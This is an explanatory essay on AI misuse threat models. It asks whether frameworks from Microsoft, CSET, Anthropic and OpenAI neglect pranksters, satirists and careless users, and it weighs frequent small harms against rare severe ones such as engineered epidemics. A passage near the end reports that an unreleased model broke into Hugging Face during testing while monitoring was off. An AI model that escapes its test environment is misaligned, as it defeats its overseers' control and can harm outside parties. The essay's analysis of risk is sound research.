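# Harm from recreational, satirical and careless users in AI misuse threat models

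## Low-intent users and what a misuse threat model is

A threat model describes who might cause harm with a system, how they might do it, and which defences should stop them. The practice comes from computer security. AI developers and government institutes now write threat models for misuse, which is use of an AI system that causes or risks harm to others. Frameworks differ on whether the harm has to be deliberate. These threat models usually focus on a capable adversary, someone who intends serious harm and has the skill, money or persistence to pursue it.

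A low-intent user is someone whose use of AI harms others although harm was not the aim. Examples are a student who fakes a photograph for a laugh, a comedian whose parody circulates as news, and an office worker who passes on as fact something a chatbot made up. Critics hold that misuse threat models neglect such people. Whether the models do and whether such neglect would be justified are separate questions.

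### The parts of a threat model

A misuse threat model has an actor, a goal, a means, a target and a defence. For a company worried about cloned voices, the actor might be a fraud gang whose goal is money. The means is a copy of the finance director's voice, which a speech generator can produce from recordings of her public talks. The target is the clerk who releases payments, and the defence is a rule that the clerk rings the director back on a known number. If the actor is instead a colleague who uses the same tool to clone her voice for a leaving party, the clip may later reach people who don't know it was a joke, and the call-back rule doesn't protect them. A spoken label at the start of the clip would protect them, but it wouldn't work against the gang, who would cut it off.

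Published schemes divide a threat model into slightly different parts. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheme that Microsoft's AI red team uses when it attacks the company's own products to find their faults. Its parts are system, actor, techniques, weakness and impact, and the actor may be adversarial or benign. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) concentrates on actor, target and vector, where the vector is the sequence of events that turns a threat into a harm. It does not list intent separately, on the ground that analysts can work it out from the actor and the vector.

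The choice of threat actor affects every later step in assessing misuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps, in which a developer states what its safeguards must achieve, preferably naming the threat actors it has in mind, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and judges whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. A developer that overlooks pranksters in the first step is unlikely to test for them later. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) starts from the ways in which threat actors could cause severe harm through a model's powerful capabilities. If tests show that the model lacks those capabilities, the developer can typically argue that no mitigations are needed. This reasoning is sensible for weapons but does not carry over to a fake photograph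 of a burning school, which an ordinary image generator can make.

Actors also differ in how they respond to safeguards. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, published by the US standards agency in 2012, uses the term "threat shifting" for adversaries changing their timing, target, resources or method to get around a safeguard. Testing a defence against them takes skilled attackers, because adversaries will look for gaps. A careless person won't, so a well-timed warning might be enough, and the useful test is whether ordinary people heed it.

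Under the NIST guide, assessors judge how likely an attack is from the adversary's intent, capability and targeting, and how likely an accident is from historical evidence and other data. An assessor who considers only adversaries therefore has less reason to count what ordinary users have already done.

### Three kinds of low-intent user

A recreational user makes or posts AI content for amusement, as a prank or out of curiosity. For example, a student might generate a picture of the school gym on fire and post it to a class group, hoping for a day off. A parent might then see it and call the fire brigade.

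A satirical user makes AI content to mock or comment, expecting the audience to see that it is not real. For example, a comedian might post an AI-generated video in which the transport minister announces a tax on walking. If someone reposts it without the comedian's name, pensioners might take it as real and call the ministry, worried about the tax.

A careless user shares or relies on AI output, or delegates tasks to AI, without the checks a reasonable person would make. For example, the treasurer of a housing association asks a chatbot to summarise new fire rules and emails the summary to two hundred tenants without opening the rules. Tenants who follow the summary will stay in their flats when the alarm sounds, although the rules require them to leave.

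One episode can involve more than one kind of user. Whoever reposted the minister's video as news was careless, whatever kind of user the comedian was. The kinds also call for different remedies. A satirist wants the audience to recognize the joke, so a label does little harm to her work, while a prank often needs to fool at least one person, and a label spoils it. The treasurer does not know that anything is false, so he has no reason to add a label.

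A low-intent user, whether recreational, satirical or careless, harms somebody else. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a somewhat different "benign user", who triggers harmful output by accident and may be the one it hurts. One of their test cases is a person in distress talking to a chatbot.

### Intent and skill

Intent and skill vary separately, so a malicious user may be an amateur and an expert may mean no harm, as these invented cases illustrate.

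| | Little skill | Much skill |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm is the aim** | A man puts his ex-partner's photograph into a "nudify" website and sends the result to her employer | A criminal group uses an AI coding agent to write malware and extort hospitals |
| **Harm is not the aim** | A student posts a fake picture of the school gym on fire | An experienced engineer lets an AI agent alter a clinic's booking system without reviewing the changes, and appointments vanish |

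Generative AI has made the top left cell easier to enter. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) interviewed 43 specialists in trust and safety, the work of protecting people from abuse online. They found that generative AI lowers the barrier to making harmful content, including deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered media showing a real person doing or saying something that did not happen. In the bottom right cell, skill can increase the harm because skilled people tend to have more access to systems.

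Many tests of dangerous capability try to measure uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from using an AI system. These tests suit cases where a lack of expertise holds an attacker back. They are less suited to cases like that of the engineer in the table, who had the expertise and lacked only a review.

### Four levels of fault

Criminal law divides intent more finely than "malicious" and "harmless". The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for American criminal statutes, distinguishes four levels of fault, and most US states use its classification. The American Law Institute, which drafted the code, reprints the definitions on its site The ALI Adviser. A person causes a result purposely if causing it is their "conscious object", and knowingly if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. They cause it recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial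 and unjustifiable risk of it, and negligently if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from what a law-abiding or reasonable person would have done.

Careless users belong mostly under negligence, though many would fall below the scale, since skipping a reasonable check is not always a gross failure. If a colleague had warned the treasurer that chatbots invent rules and he sent the email anyway, he was reckless. Satirists range more widely across the scale. A comedian who clearly labels her video may not be at fault if a stranger crops out the label. If her last three videos fooled people and she posts a fourth without a label, she is probably reckless.

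Recreational users are hard to classify by intent. The typical prankster is reckless, because he sees that someone might believe the picture and posts it anyway. But a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague to amuse his friends and sends it to the whole office can be practically certain that she will be humiliated. He literally fits the term "low-intent" because his aim is amusement, yet the law would place his state of mind one step below purpose. If he wants his friends to laugh at her humiliation, then humiliating her is his conscious object, and he is not a low-intent user.

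A single act can also involve several levels of fault, because the code attaches fault to each element of an offence separately. LawShelf, a legal education site, gives the example of a woman who bombs an aeroplane to kill two of the hundred people on board. She kills those two purposely and the other ninety-eight knowingly. Whether the student with the burning gym acted intentionally likewise depends on which result is in question. He made the picture on purpose and knew that it was false, but he was reckless about whether a parent would believe it, and perhaps negligent about the fire engine being unavailable for a real fire across town.

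Under the code, proof of a higher level of fault also satisfies a lower one, so if recklessness is enough for an offence, knowledge and purpose are too. Similarly, a definition of AI misuse that started at recklessness would cover many pranksters as well as all the adversaries, while one that required purpose would exclude every low-intent user. The analogy is limited because levels of fault are used to grade blame after the event, whereas a threat model is used to forecast harm, including harm that may come from a blameless satirist.

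### How anyone knows the motive

Researchers mostly learn about motives second-hand. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified 499 incidents from two public databases. Two coders asked, among other things, whether the harm was intentional, but they worked from incident summaries, which contain only what a reporter or editor could find out. The scheme has four categories for failures in use: malicious use, improper use (a professional task whose output the user did not properly review), undisclosed or unwelcome use, and contested use. There is no category for a hoax made as a joke, so the coder has to decide whether its maker was a "bad actor".

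Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran into the same difficulty in *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth*. They separate unintentional misuse from malicious exploitation, which they define as deliberate use of AI for harmful purposes. Their examples of malicious exploitation include an interviewee who had built a chatbot impersonating Adolf Hitler "just for fun". He may have had a worse reason than the one he gave, but by his own account he was a recreational user, and the two-way division has no category for recreational users.

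Cybersecurity analysts can often infer intent from the actor and the attack vector, since few people deploy ransomware as a prank. This works much less well for a fake photograph, because a prankster, a satirist or a propagandist could have made the same file.

Asking people directly about their motives also has problems. For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed ten people in Australia who had made and shared sexualised deepfakes, and fifteen victims. Only perpetrators mentioned curiosity as a motive, and only victims mentioned extortion. This mismatch does not prove that anyone lied, because the two groups were describing different cases and an extortionist is unlikely to volunteer for an interview. Individual accounts also included mixed motives. One man who had made sexual images of male friends for stag parties called it teasing, but also spoke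 of the pressure to perform for his friends and the attention he enjoyed. One victim attributed the abuse to a wish both to humiliate and to get a laugh out of friends. The scoping review *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence* describes research on why people create and view deepfakes as still in its infancy.

"It was a joke" may therefore be an honest account of what the maker wanted, or an excuse he made up after the police or an employer started asking questions. Flynn and colleagues heard perpetrators play down the harm in their own cases even when they accepted that such images could harm people in other cases. The motive may not matter to the victim, since her colleagues have seen the picture whether the sender was joking or angry.

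Motive matters in a threat model mainly because it helps predict what would have stopped the person. Someone who wants a laugh may give up at the first refusal, while someone who wants revenge will probably try another website. This is only a rough guide, since one of the perpetrators described the buzz of finding out what they could make, and someone curious in that way might well treat a refusal as a puzzle.

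### Where a safeguard can act

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm from a model, and it can sit in one of four layers:

- At the model layer, developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests.
- At the product layer, the company that offers the model adds filters, account limits, watermarks or warnings.
- At the platform layer, the sites where content spreads can label it, slow it down or remove it, sometimes with the help of provenance data, which is information attached to a file that records how it was made and whether AI was used.
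- At the audience layer, the people who receive the content can check it before they believe it or pass it on.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States, many of whom wanted users and the public to help address the risks, alongside government and industry. Each layer of protection also catches different people. A model can refuse to depict the burning gym, but the trouble with the minister's video began when a stranger reposted it, which the model that made it could not prevent.

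### The dispute

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work in the industry, write that most AI safety research assumes adversarial intent and overlooks the many ways systems fail by accident. They add that the same harmful output is probably worse when a benign user triggers it by accident than when someone worked to extract it. Older security practice considered accidents as well as attacks. The NIST guide lists both human error and hostile attack as sources of threats, and notes that sabotage or an administrator's mistake can take down a server. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI, 2010) sorted the risks people pose into deliberate actions, inadvertent actions and inaction.

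Neglecting low-intent users might still be the right policy. The AI Security Institute concentrates its misuse testing on chemical, biological and cyber capabilities because harms there could be particularly large. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) similarly argues that a tool does more damage when it appeals to someone who is both extremely capable and set on causing a great deal of harm. Testers have limited time, and a fake fire at a school does far less harm than an epidemic.

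Much then depends on whether frequent small harms add up to something comparable with rare severe ones, and on whether defences built against adversaries would also catch low-intent users. There is reason to doubt that they would. A request for a nerve agent recipe is suspicious on its face, but a prankster and a film student planning a scene could both ask for the same picture of a burning gym. A filter strict enough to stop the prankster will also refuse the film student.

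## What published misuse frameworks cover and leave out

Published frameworks are a good place to check the charge that threat models neglect low-intent users, because writing a framework requires deciding who might cause harm, whether that person must mean to, and how much harm counts. General accounts of how AI causes harm can mostly accommodate careless users but fit pranksters poorly. The frameworks that leading AI companies apply to their most powerful models set the threshold for harm so high that almost nothing a low-intent user does would reach it.

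### Misuse as deliberate use

Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, define misuse as the "deliberate use of generative AI tools" to carry out or assist actions that may cause harm downstream. They include attacks on AI systems but exclude accidents and harm with no discernible actor that comes from a system's own faults, such as its tendency to make up facts.

In this definition, "deliberate" describes the use, and the harm only has to be possible. The definition therefore covers the student who faked a picture of the school gym on fire, because he meant to make and post the picture, and posting it might cause harm. It also covers the comedian with the video of the transport minister. Taken literally, it covers a great deal of ordinary use, because almost any realistic image may do harm once strangers share it.

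Careless users are harder to classify. The treasurer who emailed a chatbot's summary of the fire rules to two hundred tenants used the chatbot deliberately, but the harm came from the chatbot's mistake, which looks like the kind Marchal and colleagues exclude. But they worded that exclusion for cases without a discernible actor, and the treasurer is one. Most readers would probably call it an accident and leave it out. The stranger who reposted the minister's video as news is more clearly outside the framework, since he never used a generative tool.

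Marchal and colleagues then sort cases by tactic, based mainly on what someone made and how they used it. "Falsification", for example, means depicting fabricated events, places or objects as real, so it covers the burning gym whatever the student intended. Sexual images made without consent have their own tactic, partly because companies generally treat making them as a violation however people use them. The fake nude a man made of his colleague therefore fits that tactic whether or not he was joking.

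Motive matters more when the researchers turn to goals. They discuss five: manipulating opinion, making money, committing fraud, harassing people and increasing reach. Amusement is not one of them, so an analyst would have to classify a hoax made for a laugh under something else. The researchers inferred these goals from press reports and call their inferences an "educated guess". They did notice a milder sort of misuse that is neither openly malicious nor against the tools' terms of service. Their examples are political outreach, self-promotion and advocacy that blur the line between authentic and deceptive. Unlike the student, people who do this want something from their audience, but they don't necessarily want to hurt anyone.

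Other work covers only malicious use. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sets out how to judge whether bad actors are likely to use an AI system for a given malicious purpose. Assessors first ask whether the system can serve that purpose, then how well it does so, and finally whether anyone uses it that way. In the second step, they look at quality, cost and improvement over other methods, because a more useful tool is more likely to attract a bad actor.

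Much of this would work for pranks, but the second step would need to change. How often students fake a fire probably depends less on how good the picture is than on whether the tool is already on their phones and whether their friends will laugh. The last step would carry over well because it relies on monitoring, investigations and incident databases, which can detect pranks as easily as malicious plots. But somebody first has to include pranks among the uses to look for. Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge the general problem, writing that "risk assessment is constrained by threat ideation".

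### Harm that nobody intended

A broader scheme comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied more than two hundred cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, and arrived at six mechanisms:

| Intentional harm | Unintentional harm |
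|---|---|
| **Harm by design:** a developer builds a system for a harmful purpose | **AI failure:** a system makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased output |
| **Misuse:** a user turns a system to harm against its developer's intentions | **Failure of human oversight:** the people supervising a system don't catch or overrule its mistakes |
| **Attack:** someone compromises an AI system and harm follows | **Integration harm:** a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where someone has put it |

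Careless users fit on the right-hand side. The treasurer's email would be both an AI failure and a failure of human oversight, which the scheme permits. One of Hoffmann's real cases is similar. A testing company, ETS, used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to sit an English test for a British visa. The software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Although two members of staff had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The government then cancelled visas based on those decisions.

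The student who generated the image of the burning gym has no obvious place in the table. Hoffmann mentions that people can misuse AI without malice, for instance to do their homework, but her misuse category covers only malicious use. The case doesn't fit under AI failure or failure of human oversight, because the image generator worked and nobody was supervising it. It isn't integration harm either, since that arises when a system is used in the wrong setting and nobody is misusing it.

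Hoffmann acknowledges that the two columns are a simplification and describes intent as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard of foreseeable harm in between. She treats doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. But she is referring to developers and the organisations that deploy AI, not users. An analyst who applied the same rule to the student would class his picture as an unintentional harm and find no mechanism in that column that explains it.

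She classifies "nudify" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people, as harm by design, where developer and user generally both intend the harm. This classification doesn't depend on the individual user's motive, so someone who uses such an app to amuse his friends is counted as intending harm because of the tool he chose. That is probably right, given how predictable the victim's humiliation is.

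Most of the incidents in a random sample that Hoffmann checked were unintentional. This supports the critics less than it may seem to, because the largest group was AI failures. In one such case, which involved no pranksters or careless members of the public, an Arkansas algorithm miscalculated the hours of home care that disabled people were due.

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, a guide for engineers who write threat models, comes closest to adopting the critics' view as practical advice. It notes that threat modelling has always focused on motivated adversaries, and tells engineers to plan for "accidental misuse" as well, meaning failures that cause real harm without malicious intent. It lists three patterns. In the first, users overestimate a system's intelligence and treat its output as expert judgment. In the second, they apply the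 output outside the setting it was designed for, or assume that safeguards exist where none do. In the third, they accept wrong answers, typically because the product makes errors hard to spot.

All three patterns describe careless users, whereas pranksters and satirists know that their pictures and videos are fake. The third pattern also shifts some of the blame from the user to the designer. The treasurer might have noticed the mistake if his chatbot had shown the passage of the rules behind each line of its summary.

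Some of the controls that Microsoft recommends work whatever the user's motive, such as giving an AI agent access only to the tools it needs and requiring a person's approval for actions that are risky or hard to undo. Either might have protected the clinic whose engineer let an agent alter the booking system without reviewing the changes, and either would also hinder an intruder. Microsoft tells teams to rank risks by impact, however rare they are, and to choose the type of response by frequency. This puts accidental misuse on the list, but frequent small harms will still rank low.

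Many developers write down far less than this. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected about 461,000 model cards, the descriptions developers attach to models they publish on Hugging Face. Only 14% had any section on risk, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantive, usually because the developer had left the template unfilled. The researchers used a language model to extract and sort the risks in the rest, then compared them with a large collection of risks from academic and industry frameworks and with the AI Incident Database.

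Developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias and model limitations, while researchers emphasised governance and effects on society more. Both gave malicious use and misinformation too little attention relative to how often they appear in real incidents. Rao and colleagues suggest that these harms are hard to foresee because they depend on unpredictable human behaviour. If that is right, these documents focus mainly on the model and give little attention to any of its users, so adversaries are not crowding out ordinary users.

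### Thresholds for the most powerful models

The critics' complaint applies best to the frameworks companies use for their most advanced, or "frontier", models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar purpose. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for meeting its legal duties, which covers a Californian law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. All three documents address both misuse and misaligned models, which act on goals their developers did not intend.

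| Framework | Harm that qualifies | Who or what might cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | The most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems | Anyone from people with a basic science degree to states and company insiders; misaligned AI |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Chiefly a malicious user or a misaligned model |
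| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | Chiefly malicious actors, coordinated campaigns and models that escape control |

A fake fire at a school and a video about a tax on walking both fall far below these thresholds. But a careless user can fall outside a framework because of the type of harm, even when the harm is large, as in the case of the treasurer's email. If the two hundred tenants followed the summary's instruction to stay in their flats, a bad fire could kill more than fifty of them. That would be enough deaths for the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but the harm would fit none of its four categories: cyberattack, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm.

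The thresholds of fifty deaths and $1 billion apply to a single incident. A million hoaxes that each cost $1,000 would total $1 billion, but none of them would meet the threshold. The *Preparedness Framework* does not limit its definition of severe harm to a single incident, so a large total might in theory qualify.

Other conditions make this unlikely, though. OpenAI tracks a risk most closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Net new means nobody could have produced the same result, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021. Fake nudes that people request casually and in large numbers might meet most of these conditions. Testers can measure how often a model produces them, AI has made them much cheaper to create, and a victim can't remove every copy. They don't meet the severity condition unless one counts lasting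 distress as grave injury and adds up the victims.

None of the three frameworks assumes that the attacker is an expert. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns help for people with "basic technical backgrounds", and OpenAI's equivalent concerns "novice" actors, with the model supplying the skill in both cases. For novel weapons, however, Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The frameworks therefore assume malice more consistently than they assume ability. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AGI safety likewise starts from threat actors.

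The frameworks mostly assume malicious users, but some of their wording also covers people who mean no harm. At its lower threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer argue convincingly that its products won't make individuals and small teams much more likely to cause catastrophic harm. That wording doesn't require them to intend the harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear accidents alongside attacks. These documents therefore cover some low-intent users, at least in their wording, such as a hobbyist who let a dangerous microbe escape. The refusals and filters meant to stop terrorists would probably stop him too, because his questions would look much like theirs.

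The EU's code of practice, as Hoffmann describes it, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. It requires them to identify the pathways by which a model might create a systemic risk. These pathways can include accidents as well as attacks, and Hoffmann offers her six mechanisms, three of them unintentional, as a starting point for identifying them. A school hoax would still be too small to count as a systemic risk.

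The frontier frameworks come closest to covering everyday falsehoods when they address persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, saying it did not fit the criteria. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the company was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. Persuasion partly returns in the *Frontier Governance Framework* as harmful manipulation, which OpenAI defines as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and illustrates with influence operations and election interference. A comedian who posts a satirical video has no such strategy, even if thousands of people believe it. OpenAI adds that monitoring after release may suit harmful manipulation risks better than testing beforehand.

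OpenAI is rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the decision in August and gave two reasons: OpenAI's Astra model appeared to be approaching the framework's critical level for cyberattack, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face during testing. The old thresholds were still in use in September, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the critical level.

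Neither reason involves pranksters or satirists, but the second is relevant to carelessness. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that broke out, because the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. OpenAI's framework would treat the breach as the act of a misaligned model, but skilled people who meant no harm had also given an AI system more freedom than they should have.

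### The division-of-labour reply

Anthropic and OpenAI both say in their frameworks that they address other harms elsewhere. Anthropic writes that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, and that its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts deal with other concerns. OpenAI writes that its wider safety work covers many harms below the severe level, and that it set a high bar for this framework so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. On this view, leaving pranksters out of a catastrophic-risk framework is not neglect, because other policies and safety work address less severe harms.

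The reply has considerable merit. People who can judge whether a filter would stop a bioweapons team are not obviously the right people to decide what to do about fake school fires, and trust and safety is an established field with its own specialists. Hoffmann gives a further reason to treat the two problems separately. Defenders can design measures aimed at an identifiable person with a motive, whereas addressing unintentional harm usually requires several parties to act.

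OpenAI also listed where it would handle its work on persuasion. The Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, barred using its products to manipulate political views. Company policy prohibited using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. Staff investigate misuse, including influence operations, and OpenAI helps steer C2PA, which works on provenance data.

These measures are a second line of defence, but most of them differ in kind from the frameworks' procedures for severe harms. For those harms, OpenAI commits to thresholds, tests before release, a written report on safeguards, review by an internal advisory group, and withholding the model if the safeguards aren't good enough. Anthropic promises public risk reports and aims to have outside experts review them. Neither framework contains a comparable procedure for the harms it doesn't cover. The companies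 may still test for those harms, but the frameworks don't commit them to any level of performance.

An acceptable-use rule also has a different purpose from a threat model. It prohibits certain uses and gives the company grounds to suspend anyone who violates it. This may deter a prankster who has read the rule, or who loses his account after a complaint. It does little for the treasurer, who doesn't know anything is wrong. Investigators looking for covert influence campaigns are unlikely to find him either.

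It is also unclear whether both preparedness work and trust and safety work are getting done. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders can read a framework but have little way to see who works on it, and the same is true of trust and safety.

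### What falls between the two

Careless users get a fair amount of attention in these documents, chiefly from Hoffmann and Microsoft, so "neglect" is too strong a word for them. It is more accurate for recreational and satirical users. Marchal and colleagues include them only through a broad definition, and neither Hoffmann's mechanisms nor Microsoft's three patterns describe them. The frontier frameworks leave out nearly all low-intent harm, but openly and for a stated reason.

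The most serious harm that the published frameworks still don't clearly cover is a large accident that a careless user causes with an obedient model. Suppose an engineer at a power company tells an AI agent to tidy up some control software and approves the changes without reading them, and a region loses electricity for a week. OpenAI describes safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models, and calls these two of the main ways that severe harm can happen, so it allows that there are others. But safeguards designed to detect bad intent would find none here, because the engineer meant no harm and the model did what he asked. Microsoft's advice about human approval is more relevant, but it only helps if people read what they approve.

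Someone who reposts a satirical video as news may never have had an account with the company whose model made it. In that case, the company's usage policy doesn't bind him and it can't suspend him, so only the platform where he posted the video can act. If the comedian's name and label are gone, the platform may be unable to tell that the video began as a joke.

Some pranks break no rule. A picture of a gym on fire shows no real person, contains nothing sexual and gives no dangerous instructions. A developer could forbid all deceptive images, but that would also stop a film student who wants the same picture. Hoffmann describes the same trade-off for phishing, where a restriction that blocks harmful emails will probably block ordinary ones too.

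The last gap is small harms that add up, and dividing the work between two teams may make it worse. The catastrophic-risk team looks for single disasters and can overlook a hoax that wastes one fire crew's afternoon. The trust-and-safety team handles that hoax as one complaint among many. If the same thing happens at ten thousand schools, both teams can follow their procedures correctly without anyone having to add up the harm.

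## The argument over frequent small harms and rare severe ones

A hoax that wastes a fire crew's afternoon is a small harm and an engineered epidemic is an enormous one, but the hoax is much more likely to happen. Risk analysts often compare such harms by multiplying how likely each is by how bad it would be. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, lists this product as one of four common meanings of the word "risk". For AI misuse, the calculation is:

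**expected harm = number of users × chance that each causes harm × average severity**

An analyst calculates the expected harm from each kind of user and adds up the results. Expected harm is an average over many years, and the harm in any single year may not be close to it.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Casual users are people who use AI without wanting to hurt anyone, and low-intent users are the few of them who cause harm.

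| | Casual users | Capable adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| **Number** | 100 million | 100 |
| **Chance that each causes harm in a year** | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| **Average severity** | $5,000 | $1 billion |
| **Expected harm per year** | $50 million | $1 billion |

The adversaries account for twenty times as much expected harm, although there are a million casual users for each of them. But this depends on the adversaries' 1 in 100 chance of success, which is the hardest figure in the table to estimate. If that chance were below 0.05%, casual users would account for more of the expected harm.

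Experience can rule out some values. At 1%, a hundred adversaries would cause about one billion-dollar disaster a year. If they acted independently, the chance of three years without one would be only 5%, so three quiet years would be fairly good evidence that 1% is too high. They would be much weaker evidence against 0.3%, because the chance of three quiet years would then be about 40%.

A developer choosing between safeguards has to compare how much harm each would prevent, because a safeguard removes only part of a harm. Suppose a labelling scheme would remove 60% of the casual harm, saving $30 million a year, and a stricter filter would remove 10% of the severe harm. The filter would save $100 million a year if each adversary had a 1% chance of success, but less than $30 million if the chance were below 0.3%. Between 0.05% and 0.3%, adversaries would cause more of the expected harm but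 the labels would prevent more harm than the filter, so a developer could be right to build the labels first.

### Heavy tails and permanent losses

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies a more detailed version of this formula to a real threat, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. The model begins with the number of people who have relevant training. It then estimates what share could make a virus, what share the authorities would stop, how many of the rest would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die.

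He estimates a baseline 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year. He then supposes that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps people plan attacks. Without further precautions, the chance rises to about 1% a year, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion. Casual users would have to cause twenty million harms of $5,000 every year to match that.

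Harm of this kind has a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme events account for most of the total. If the chance of such an epidemic is 0.15% a year, an analyst looking back over fifty years would have a 93% chance of finding none. Righetti's central estimate is that an epidemic, once it took off, could kill 2.5 million people. Anyone who ranks threats by past harm will therefore tend to rank this one too low.

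Low-intent users can also cause rare, severe harm. In the worked example, a careless engineer who caused one $50 million blackout a year would double the total for casual users. A fake picture of a school fire could do less damage, though it could still delay a fire engine that someone else needs. Heavy tails are therefore a reason to prioritize severe harm, which comes mostly from adversaries but also from careless people who control important systems.

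Another reason to put severe harm first is that some losses are permanent. Schools and fire brigades can learn from repeated fire hoaxes and improve their procedures, but society cannot safely learn to handle engineered epidemics by going through many of them. Small harms can also be permanent for the victim, since a fake nude may circulate for the rest of her life. But she can still turn to the police, courts and friends for help, whereas a large enough disaster could overwhelm them too.

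Institutions also routinely absorb many small harms. Fire brigades plan for false alarms, newspapers print corrections and insurers pay claims. A billion dollars of damage spread across a country over a year may hardly strain them, while the same damage in one city on one day could close its hospitals. The formula gives both the same value, so it probably understates the case for concentrating on adversaries.

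### How reliable the severe estimates are

Righetti's central estimate of 14,000 expected deaths has a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed his model and gave a median of 8,000, with a similarly wide range. These estimates also assume that AI would give far more people the ability to make a virus.

A randomised trial tested part of that assumption. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a study on which Righetti was a senior author. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic,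 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. AI did seem to help people get started, and for 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached that stage. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results across tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced success somewhat or increased it considerably.

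This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Models have since improved a great deal. The trial also tested only novices, who worked on separate tasks with materials supplied, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. It provides little evidence about what a trained and well-funded team could do with AI. In the worked example, the trial would be a reason to count fewer people as capable adversaries, but not to change the chance that each capable adversary succeeds.

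Specialists had expected the AI group to do much better. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% of people with AI would complete the core tasks, and the virologists' median was 40%.

The same people also estimated the chance that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident. A quarter of them put it at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a two-hundredfold gap. In the worked example, a twentyfold change in the adversaries' chance of success would make the two kinds of user equally harmful. Critics therefore have good reason to say that estimates of severe harm are too uncertain to show which kind of user does more harm.

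Doubt about a high estimate of a severe risk reduces expected harm only modestly, unless the analyst is confident that the estimate is wrong. Suppose an analyst thinks that 0.005% and 1% are equally likely to be the right figure for the risk. The average is about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure and about 100 times the lower one.

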